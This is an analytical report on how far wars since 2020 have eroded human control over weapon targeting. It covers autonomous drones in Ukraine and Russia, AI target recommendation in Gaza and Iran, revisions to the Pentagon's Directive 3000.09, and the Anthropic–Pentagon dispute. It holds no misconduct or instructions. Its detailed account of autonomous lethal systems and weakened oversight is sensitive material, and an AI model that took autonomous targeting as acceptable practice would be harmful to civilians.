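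In autumn 2020, Azerbaijan fought Armenian forces for 44 days over Nagorno-Karabakh. Videos published by its defence ministry confirm that it used loitering munitions, mostly Israeli ones. Some could home in on radars, but otherwise no public evidence shows that any of them chose its own target. The Harpy, an older Israeli model, finds radars by their signals and attacks them without an operator, which makes it one of the few undisputed examples of an autonomous weapon. A transmitting radar near a front line is usually military, so an army gives up less control by letting a weapon hunt radars than by letting it hunt trucks.

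### The loitering munition study

Bode and Watts followed their catalogue of air defence systems with a study of loitering munitions in 2023. As Bode summarises it, the models built to attack people have ranges of between 5 and 50 kilometres. A drone with the longest range could come down anywhere in a circle of about 7,900 square kilometres, a hundred times the area that the shortest-range model can reach. A commander will normally send it to a small part of that circle, but some models can stay in the air for six hours, so nobody knows at launch exactly who or what will be there when an operator has to decide whether to approve an attack.

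The operator may then approve too easily. People under stress tend to trust a machine's suggestions, and someone watching through a drone's camera may know too little about the place to doubt them. Bode and Watts also expect that an army whose drones could attack without approval will eventually let them. This happened with Patriot's automatic mode, which crews had orders not to use in 1984 but switched on in 1991.

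The study has the same limits as the air defence catalogue. Since 2022, most evidence about what soldiers do has come from Ukraine.

### Why jamming moves decisions on board

Soldiers put jammers beside whatever they want to protect, so radio interference is usually worst near the target, and the pilot tends to lose the link to the drone in the last few hundred metres. Software that can keep an object in the camera picture doesn't need the link for that stretch.

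In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot recalls launching from almost anywhere early in the war but says each flight now takes extensive planning. The article gives an estimate that AI raised the hit rate of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, small quadcopters that pilots fly by camera, from 30–50% to about 80%. Pilots are also in danger. In October 2024 Russian forces captured and executed nine drone operators in Russia's Kursk region, part of which Ukraine then held.

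An army can keep a pilot in control of a drone despite jamming by using a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed and lets the pilot see the target until impact. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026) reports that 32% of Ukrainian drones and 24% of Russian drones used cables in April 2026. The military news site is not a strong source for such precise numbers, but large-scale use of cables on both sides is well established. Cables add weight, can snag and limit a drone's range, but because armies can use them to keep a person in control, jamming alone cannot justify letting software choose targets.

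### Three steps from pilot to machine

Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. In May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that strikes by itself after an operator picks the target. Both sides were then using software for the final approach and leaving the choice of target to people. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reported that Ukrainian systems rarely found, selected and attacked a target entirely on their own.

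Terminal guidance then spread quickly. According to Trench Art, a newsletter about the war, it reached Ukraine's short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and its fixed-wing drones, which strike well behind the front, in 2026. In October 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital affairs, told Resilience Media (*Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov*) that the government ultimately wanted machine vision and AI on "100%" of frontline drones.

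Some newer systems fall between terminal guidance and choosing their own targets. Firstpost's *Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how to attack Russian military* (2025) describes a group of drones that coordinated and chose the moment of attack, a decision left to the pilot at Borysivka. In Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry says an interceptor destroyed a Russian Shahed, a long-range attack drone, with 95% of the engagement automated. The Shahed carried nobody, so a wrong decision about it would have done much less harm than one about a person.

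It is less clear whether a person or the software chooses the target for Ukraine's long-range attack drones. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) reports the ministry's explanation that onboard software takes over from manual guidance on the final approach and identifies military equipment in the video. That description would fit both a drone looking for one fuel truck that a person had marked and a drone free to attack any fuel truck it recognised.

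| Method | Who picks the target | Who steers the last stretch | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link | Pilot | Pilot | Standard since 2022 |
| Fibre-optic cable | Pilot | Pilot | 32% of Ukrainian and 24% of Russian drones, April 2026 |
| Terminal guidance | Pilot | Software | Large numbers of short-range Ukrainian drones from 2025 |
| Interceptor | Operator, with one click | Software | One announced combat success, June 2026 |
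| Machine choice | Software, within limits people set | Software | A few reported tests, 2024 to 2026 |

Neither army publishes how many of its strikes used each method, but the share in which a machine chose the target must be tiny. Ukraine's drone branch reported that it had struck more than 20,000 Russian soldiers in November 2026 and more than 50,000 over the autumn, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). The two best-known reports of machines choosing targets in Ukraine involve five deaths in more than two years. There may have been other such deaths, since a drone without a link sends its users no video, but it would take thousands to make the share more than tiny.

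The third step is nevertheless getting closer. Kramer (2026) reported in *Enter the killer robots*, a New York Times article, that AI in Ukrainian weapons was still in its infancy and mostly helped pilots recognise camouflaged equipment. Fedorov's aides told Kramer that the technology focused on equipment, not soldiers. But the ministry had gathered more than five million annotated battlefield videos to train AI models, and some show people running or hiding as a drone closes in. Such footage could teach software to recognise people as targets.

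### The test near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist about a test carried out around mid-2024. In his account, as summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and says the drones attacked after a switch to "Terminator mode".

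If the account is accurate, people chose the area and the time but did not specify even the type of target, and the software did the rest. The laws of war protect soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, but a drone set to hit everything would have attacked them too.

Kokhanovskyy is the only source for the claim, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. He had reason to know, but he also had something to gain, because he wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous attacks and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones. However, he admitted to something his own government forbids, which most people would avoid making up. His account is best treated as a plausible claim by one side.

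It may not have been the first such attack either. According to the Lieber Institute, Ukraine already claimed in 2023 that it was using drones against Russian targets without human oversight.

The test was a one-off. Ukraine was short of soldiers and under heavy attack, and the weapon could apparently kill without a pilot, yet Ukraine did not adopt it. In Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, an academic infers that the test must have shown that attacks work better with people in the loop. The official ban or fear of losing Western support would explain the decision equally well. All three explanations suggest that war doesn't automatically remove limits on autonomy. But officials at the press conference where Kokhanovskyy spoke also indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

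A more authoritative admission came from Fedorov in July 2026, after President Volodymyr Zelensky had dismissed him as defence minister. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) reports his statement that Ukraine had tested, in strikes on occupied Crimea, a drone that chooses its own targets with no radio link to a pilot. The drone was not in mass production. *NYT* (2026), from the independent Russian news site Meduza, adds that nobody had reported any deaths from those strikes. Fedorov's account is the firmest evidence that Ukraine has used such a weapon in combat, because he had recently been the official in charge and spoke on the record.

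### The drone at the petrol station

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026) reported two dead and nine injured, and the death toll later rose to three. One of the dead was Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had tried to run. In August, Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026) reported that the drone that killed them had chosen its exact target by itself.

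The drone was a Molniya, a cheap plywood model that Russia has also flown without a control link. Ukrainian officers and forensic experts told Kramer that people had programmed it to fly to that station, and that near the end of the flight, software trained to recognise propane tanks was to pick one out. The drone never reached a tank. According to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, it failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there.

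Reporters photographed small Nvidia computers inside two other Molniyas from attacks on the city, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Investigators say the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that none of the six or so in the group on 6 July was transmitting. This evidence rules out a remote pilot but does not prove that the drone chose its own target, because a drone can use a camera and computer to follow stored terrain images to a fixed point.

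The code is the stronger evidence. Ukrainian officials say the computer was unencrypted and that they could see which objects the drone had been trained to attack. Outsiders have not published an examination of that code, and Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article. Kateryna Bondar of the Washington think tank CSIS told Kramer that the computer module was the best proof that Russia was "experimenting" with autonomous AI, which is a narrower conclusion than the headline. The claim that the drone chose its target autonomously therefore comes from one side, but the physical evidence for it is unusually good.

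Even if all of it is true, people made the worst decision, to attack a petrol station in a city. Russian forces have made similar decisions with piloted drones. Residents of Kherson describe Russian pilots hunting civilians in a "human safari", according to the Lieber Institute. The narrower effect of autonomy in Zaporizhzhia was that nobody could call off the attack when Bubynets came into view.

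On 2 December Russia struck Kyiv with drones that have autonomous guidance, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in the city since May, aiming at petrol stations and military recruitment offices. Kryzhanivska writes that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but this does not show that the drones over Kyiv did so.

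### Gaza

In Gaza the dispute is over how much the people who approve strikes check the targets. Israel's army has acknowledged using a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack. The army says it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In the 2014 war it struck between 5,000 and 6,000 in 51 days, so the daily rate was about four times as high in 2023. Software probably contributed to the increase, but Israel also had much larger aims in 2023.

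The best-known figures on review times come from Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender, a system that scores people by their likely links to militant groups, marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects early in the war. One reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

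At that speed, one person would have needed about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days, to review all 37,000 names. An error rate of 10% would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked. Both calculations use the officers' highest figure for the number of names, and the army did not attack everyone on the list.

Israel's army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a database can also rank suspects, and officers under pressure can spend only 20 seconds on an examination that the rules require. The volume of strikes is confirmed, but the review times are in dispute.

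Bode adds that people tend to prefer doing something to doing nothing, which makes short reviews worse. An officer with a long list of suggested targets would be exposed to both this tendency and the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions.

GIGA (2026), a paper from a research institute in Hamburg, lists Gaza among the places where armies have deployed autonomous weapons. The accounts of Lavender and the Gospel do not support that description, because a person approved each strike, even if the review was brief.

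### Iran and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven, a system from the data company Palantir that gathers intelligence and suggests targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. That average reflects how many decisions people had to make in a day, not how long each review took, because many teams worked at once.

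One American strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. American officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Its general position is that AI may help detect and rank targets while a person decides on each attack. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

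The strike and the deaths are confirmed, but the software's role is disputed. Outdated information misled officers using paper maps long before Maven existed. The question for human control is whether the campaign moved too fast for anyone to notice that the information was old.

### The argument that control has moved earlier

Some people who accept this evidence deny that it shows a loss of control. They point out that a gunner cannot call back a shell, yet nobody says that artillery is out of human control. The commander exercises control before firing, by choosing the target and studying the area. On this view, people also control an autonomous weapon in advance, when they write its software, train it to recognise certain objects and set the boundaries of its search. Kramer reports a bolder argument, that armies should be obliged to use weapons with AI because these can at least observe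 what they are about to hit.

In Ukraine, the terminal guidance that crews use every day makes the last human decision come a few seconds earlier. Little can change in that time, so crews have lost some control, but not much.

The argument gets weaker as the gap between the decision and the attack grows. Bode and Watts' figures imply a gap of up to six hours for some loitering munitions. If press accounts are right, the gap in Minab was probably much longer, because someone had judged the site a target based on old information. An early decision is sound only while the facts behind it remain true, so someone has to check them again before the attack.

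Early control means little if the early decision was to hit everything in an area, as it was in the test near Chasiv Yar. The planners had in effect decided that nobody there deserved protection. That may have been close to the truth on that part of the front in 2024, but it would be false in almost any town.

In Gaza, a person made the last decision, but the important choices had come earlier, when someone decided what score made a person a suspect and how long officers should spend on each name. If the officers' account is accurate, an inquiry into only the officer who gave final approval would miss the people with the most control. Defenders of early control should therefore want a record of who made those earlier choices and why.

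GIGA notes that much of this early work is done by civilian engineers who are outside the chain of command and may never learn how an army uses their software. In the war on Iran, for example, Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a person makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). A supplier cannot answer for an attack if it does not know whether its product was used.

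The type of software also matters. GIGA distinguishes systems that stop learning before an army deploys them from systems that keep learning in use. Lawyers can test the first kind in advance, but the second may behave differently by the time it attacks. The scholars Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey argue in Asia Times that testing would not be enough even for the first kind. The laws of war require someone to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and Schwarz and Dorsey argue that nobody can reduce this judgement about a particular situation to numbers beforehand.

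That objection seems right for cities and weaker for places without civilians. A commander who sends a drone for ten minutes over a stretch of sea that holds only warships can make all the necessary judgments before launch. Exercising control before launch can therefore be enough if the area is small, the time is short and the information is recent. Most of the reported attacks since 2020 fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

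### What stayed after the fighting

| War | Who decided differently | Evidence | Fighting | Ten years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | Drones may have chosen targets | Disputed | Ceasefire, October 2020 | 2030 |
| Nagorno-Karabakh | Operators, as far as anyone knows | Use of the drones confirmed, autonomy not shown | Ceasefire, November 2020, then a one-day offensive in 2023 | 2030, or 2033 |
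| Gaza | Software suggested targets and officers approved them | Volume confirmed, review times disputed | Ceasefire, October 2025, with strikes since | 2035 at the earliest |
| Iran | Software suggested targets and officers approved them | Use confirmed, role in Minab disputed | Began in February 2026 | 2036 at the earliest |
| Ukraine | Software steers the last stretch, and in a few tests picks the target | Guidance confirmed, most tests claimed by one side | Continues | No date |

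The wars that have ended provide little evidence for or against a ratchet, in which wartime losses of human control persist after the fighting. Nobody has shown that machine choice of targets increased in Libya or Nagorno-Karabakh, so we can't calculate how much of any increase remained. The Kargu-2 drone did outlast the fighting in Libya. Its maker now gives the assurance that an operator is in charge, which is a stricter norm than it stated before, but outsiders cannot tell whether the software also changed.

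Gaza would be a better case because the reported change was large. Measuring it would require knowing how long Israeli analysts now spend on each suggested target. The wartime figure came from anonymous officers, and getting a peacetime figure would probably require more officers to talk.

Some of the forces that could keep autonomy in place are already visible in Ukraine. Fedorov told Kramer that he had raised the share of the weapons procurement budget spent on drones and other new technology from 60% to 90%, and that the change had gone too far for his dismissal to reverse it. He is not a neutral source. Generals had fought his plans and, by his account, so had suppliers of artillery shells. Their resistance shows that lobbying can also favour older weapons, though the dispute was more about money and tactics than about whether a person should approve each attack.

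All of this evidence comes from wartime, because the war in Ukraine is still going on. Talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026 ended without a breakthrough. On 4 December American, European and Ukrainian officials met online to prepare for another round, but no date had been set, according to *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026). Russia attacked Kyiv every day that week. Until the fighting stops, nobody can say how much autonomy either army will keep, or whether it has reached its wartime peak.

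## Military doctrine on autonomy, 2012 to 2026

Armed forces began writing about autonomy well before the present wars, and the record since 2012 includes three kinds of change. A government can rewrite a rule, for example by dropping a check. It can keep the rule but speed up approvals under it. It can also build offices and careers around a weapon. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, which publishes far more than other military powers.

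### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which Deputy Defence Secretary Ashton Carter signed in November 2012. That version required weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 revision kept those words, and neither version defines them.

The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. Yet in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official describes the directive as keeping a human in the loop.

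The directive classifies weapons by who picks the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected, though it may steer itself to them. A specific group is a particular formation of tanks, for example, rather than a type of tank. A drone sent after one column of fuel trucks is therefore semi-autonomous, but it would be autonomous if it were sent after any fuel truck it could find.

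The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. The officials must confirm, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this approval. Neither do supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attack, provided they fire at equipment and not at people. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

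The word "appropriate" leaves reviewers to decide how much human judgment is enough. A service could propose a drone that searches a district for targets for six hours and argue that the commander's judgment before launch is enough. The three officials might agree or refuse, and outsiders would probably never know. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that as of 2019 no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. A Pentagon spokesperson later told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not discuss the process for any particular weapon.

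### The 2023 revision

The revised text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), loosened some requirements and tightened others.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| When an attack must end | Within the time the commander intended | Within the time and the area the commander intended |
| A semi-autonomous drone that loses its link | Must not pick new targets, or it needs senior review | Needs senior review if it has any mode meant to be autonomous |
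| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from review | Those protecting crewed vehicles, ships and bases | The same, plus those protecting drones and uncrewed vessels |
| Testing | "Will ensure" that the weapon works as expected | "Will provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Waiver for urgent military need | Cannot cover the legal review | Names no exception, though a separate paragraph still requires a legal review |

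Removing the 2012 sentence about lost communications changes less than it appears to for a jammed drone, because a drone that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails would need senior approval under either version. The new limit on area may matter more, since it still applies after the link is lost. The definition of an autonomous weapon also changed slightly. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, quoted the 2012 wording, "without further intervention by a human operator", and the new text has only "an operator". The glossary defines an operator as a person, so this change has no practical effect.

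The Pentagon's revised directive on autonomy in weapons systems took effect in January 2023, eleven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but the war probably did not cause the revision. According to Lawfare, the directive's ten-year term ended in 2022. The Pentagon attributed the revision to new technology, changes in the department's structure and a changed security environment, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Michael Horowitz, the official in charge, told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change".

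The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons had more effect on the speed of approval. Lawfare reports that some leaders in the department had treated the review as a barrier because nobody was sure what it covered. The new version came with a flowchart and a working group to advise the services. Experts told Breaking Defense that this made a vague process possible to complete.

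### The order of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year. The department had published no update by 5 December, so the 2023 version was apparently still in force. The defence act for 2024 requires the department to notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days, so lawmakers should hear of a new version even if the public does not.

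The order directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A drone with no radio link would not meet that definition during its flight, unless the correction can wait until the next flight. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the order as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed.

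A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to warn against a rushed update. Gallego (2026) worried about changes that would shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. According to the Office of Senator Gallego, he asked how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops, and whether enemies might provoke accidents to make the United States lose its foreign bases. Some human control over Patriot was restored after 2003 because of friendly fire.

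CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. The report calls for a wider definition that treats the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more modest update. Even a better definition could make it harder to tell whether human control had declined, because the counts before and after the change would cover different weapons. Under a yearly review, unlike a sunset clause, nothing lapses if nobody acts.

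The order may have removed one explicit guarantee. It rescinded a memorandum that Joe Biden signed in October 2024, along with "associated guidance". According to *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a framework issued with that memorandum barred agencies from using AI to take the human out of the loop in actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The public text of the new order contains no replacement, though the order also called for a classified annex.

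### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The order also settled, as far as a president can, whether a supplier may set its own limits on how the military uses its product. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The armed forces were already using Anthropic's model Claude, but the company refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems.

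Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that today's AI models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he did not rule such weapons out for good. The government argued that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out, and that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

In August a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, accepting the security argument. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still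 stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Neither side was asking a court to decide how much human control is enough. Directive 3000.09 allows fully autonomous weapons after review, so "any lawful use" includes them, and Anthropic wanted a stricter limit than American policy sets. A supplier's refusal would have resembled the locks on nuclear bombs in that no commander could have waived it, but the military could easily have avoided it by buying from someone else. The June order now requires contracts to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on. It also directs agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies may make exceptions for up to a year at a time, while Directive 3000.09's waiver for urgent military need has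 no such time limit.

### Faster approval under the same rules

Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the guidance, in a corrected version dated 5 November 2026, requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force. An officer who refuses a request must now account for it on the record, and the article mentions no matching record for approvals. Legal reviews continue, but they now reach the Pentagon's lawyers through the task force's own legal adviser.

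The targets are drones, so quick approvals reduce human control only slightly unless a crewed aircraft is nearby. The memo also does not appear to change who must approve a shot. DiNapoli records that in 2021 an army colonel in the counter-drone office told reporters, "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop".

A more important change may have come in April, when the Pentagon reportedly approved new joint doctrine on targeting without announcing it. The public can read only the 2018 edition. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a software company's article relaying a Bloomberg report, says that under the new text people supervise strikes started by AI instead of starting them, and may have only seconds to veto them. That would move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". This description is second-hand, but the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force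 Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) confirms that the joint text has changed. The Air Force's own version adopts more than 50 revised definitions from it and adds requirements to reduce harm to civilians.

### A command for drones

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the armed forces' twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). A four-star officer would lead it. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) attributes the decision mainly to a purchasing system that cannot keep up with the technology. Two weeks later, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each service will also set up its own component.

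Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives the timetable from a memo of 30 November:

- by 4 December, guidance to the armed forces, including directions to the services on career fields for robotics
- by 31 December, talks with Congress about the command's powers over purchasing
- by 7 January 2027, a nominee for commander
- by 1 October 2027, a first working version of the command

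Creating a new combatant command requires a law. If Congress does not pass one, according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

The memo describes the command's mission as building cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. That description does not mention who approves an attack, and the command could in principle run drones that people control throughout. For the ratchet, the career fields may matter more than the mission. A sergeant with a robotics career, like the officials in Higgs's theory, has reasons to defend the weapons long after any particular memo has lapsed. The Pentagon did something similar for targeting software in March, weeks into the war with Iran. It made Maven a programme of record, which gives it stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

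### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. The Arms Control Association reports that the bill would write the directive's review into law and keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but add some detail. Weapons would have to allow human supervision and include a way to stop an attack. The department would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and log failures and near misses.

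On a plain reading, a drone without a radio link could not meet the bill's requirement for a way to intervene, so the bill would be stricter than anything the Pentagon has written for itself. It would also ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. A law would be harder to rescind than the 2024 framework.

The draft also contains the phrase "ultimate human responsibility", from a provision by Senator Mark Kelly. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe the provision's aim as keeping people in charge of lethal force. By itself the phrase is weak, since a commander can be responsible for a weapon he cannot stop. Enforcement could also be weak, because the office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

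The committee favored wider use of autonomy. It urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and proposed a robotics command more than three months before Hegseth announced his. Congress had not finished the bill by 3 December, when members were still considering chip export controls for it, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Congress could still change or drop the autonomy provisions.

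### Other countries' written positions

Ukraine's rule is that a person makes the final decision to attack. Officials have stated it repeatedly, but no well-known public text sets out definitions, exemptions and waivers the way the American directive does. A later government could therefore loosen the rule without publishing anything, and outsiders would have trouble telling when it changed.

Israel's army has mostly explained its procedures in response to specific accusations, as it did over Lavender, rather than in a general published rule. Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for weapons that use AI in 2022, and in the treaty talks Russia has argued that each state should choose its own form of human control. China declared in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In 2018, Chinese diplomats had described autonomous weapons as ones that nobody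 can stop once they start, a definition that would exclude almost any weapon an army would want to buy.

Britain's defence ministry, in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry accepts that this may mean supervising the weapon live or only setting its limits in advance. NATO's 2021 AI strategy calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", words the Pentagon had adopted for its own AI principles in February 2020. NATO's wording thus comes partly from the United States, and it predates the full-scale war in Ukraine.

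Australia, a close ally outside NATO, published a defence AI policy in March 2026. In an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, an author complains that the policy has principles but no standard an officer could apply. An officer may have ninety seconds to judge a recommendation from software that an ally built.

### The case for speed

Defenders of faster targeting say that most of the time it saves was not spent on judgment. In the Pentagon's older process, large staffs collected reports, matched coordinates and passed files between offices. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps using Maven needed 20 people for work that took 2,000 in 2003. It quotes Admiral Brad Cooper as saying in March, during the war with Iran, that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI cuts processes from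 hours or days to seconds.

Joseph Votel, a retired general who ran American operations in the Middle East until 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command often left information unused because it had too few analysts. Software that reads all of it could give the person who decides a fuller picture, and knowledge of the target is part of meaningful human control. A commander who gets a file in a minute instead of a day also has more time to think about it.

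The argument is sound, but it depends on how the army uses the time it saves. A staff that works a hundred times faster can examine each target for longer, or it can attack many more targets. On the first day of the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets. Speed also does not correct out-of-date information or people's habit of trusting a machine's suggestions, which Global Security Review fears is growing.

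An army could settle much of this from its own logs by comparing how long people spent on each recommendation, and how many they rejected, before and after the software arrived. If both fell, that would show that faster work had weakened judgment. If reviews got longer and rejections held steady, Cooper would be right. No armed force has published such figures.

Approving a weapon in three months instead of two years need not give its operator less time to make a decision, and the 2023 flowchart probably did no harm. But Gallego feared that the Pentagon would speed up approval by cutting tests, which are the main way to learn whether operators understand the weapon.

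### What a later government could undo

| Change | Kind | Reason given | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, revised January 2023 | Text, and faster approval | New technology, reorganisation and security | A new directive |
| Maven as a permanent programme, March 2026 | Organisation | Stable funding for commanders | A budget decision, and a replacement |
| Joint targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Text, unpublished | Not public | A new edition and retraining |
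| Presidential order, June 2026 | Text, and faster approval | Bureaucracy, and rivals' progress | A new order |
| Counter-drone guidance, November 2026 | Faster approval | Drones over American bases | A memo |
| Autonomous Warfare Command, planned for 2027 | Organisation | Slow purchasing, and cheap drones beating costly weapons | A law, if Congress creates it, and new posts for its staff |

Few of these documents rest on lessons from a particular war. The command comes closest. Hegseth compared cheap drones with the longbows that beat armoured French knights at Agincourt, and the argument that they can defeat expensive weapons draws heavily on the war in Ukraine. The June order instead cites rivals that use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Similarly, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that some senior American leaders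 say the country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. If rivalry is the reason for developing these weapons, that reason would remain after peace in Ukraine.

American officers were also moving away from the human in the loop before the present wars. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded the defence of North America, told senators that the armed forces had to move from having a human in the loop to having one on the loop, so that decisions could keep pace with events. By 2024 Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, doubted that a person could be in the loop for every autonomous decision. DiNapoli, an army lawyer who quotes both men, wants the Pentagon to replace the idea of the loop with meaningful human control, which he thinks it already applies in a disjointed way. A fair estimate of the wars' effect has to exclude this earlier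 shift.

The written policies are the easiest part to reverse. Biden's 2024 memorandum lasted less than twenty months, and a new president could cancel the June order as quickly. Dismantling the command would be harder because the services would have to reassign its officers and end the career paths they are now creating. By the 2030s, many of those officers will have done no other kind of work.

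## The export market for combat-tested autonomy, 2020 to 2026

Exports could weaken human control in countries that were never at war, even if the army that first loosened it tightens it again in peacetime. The spread of autonomy is harder to track than that of piloted drones such as the Bayraktar, which are fairly easy to count, because autonomy is mostly software. A company can sell it inside a drone, as a separate module, or as part of a licence to build the weapon abroad.

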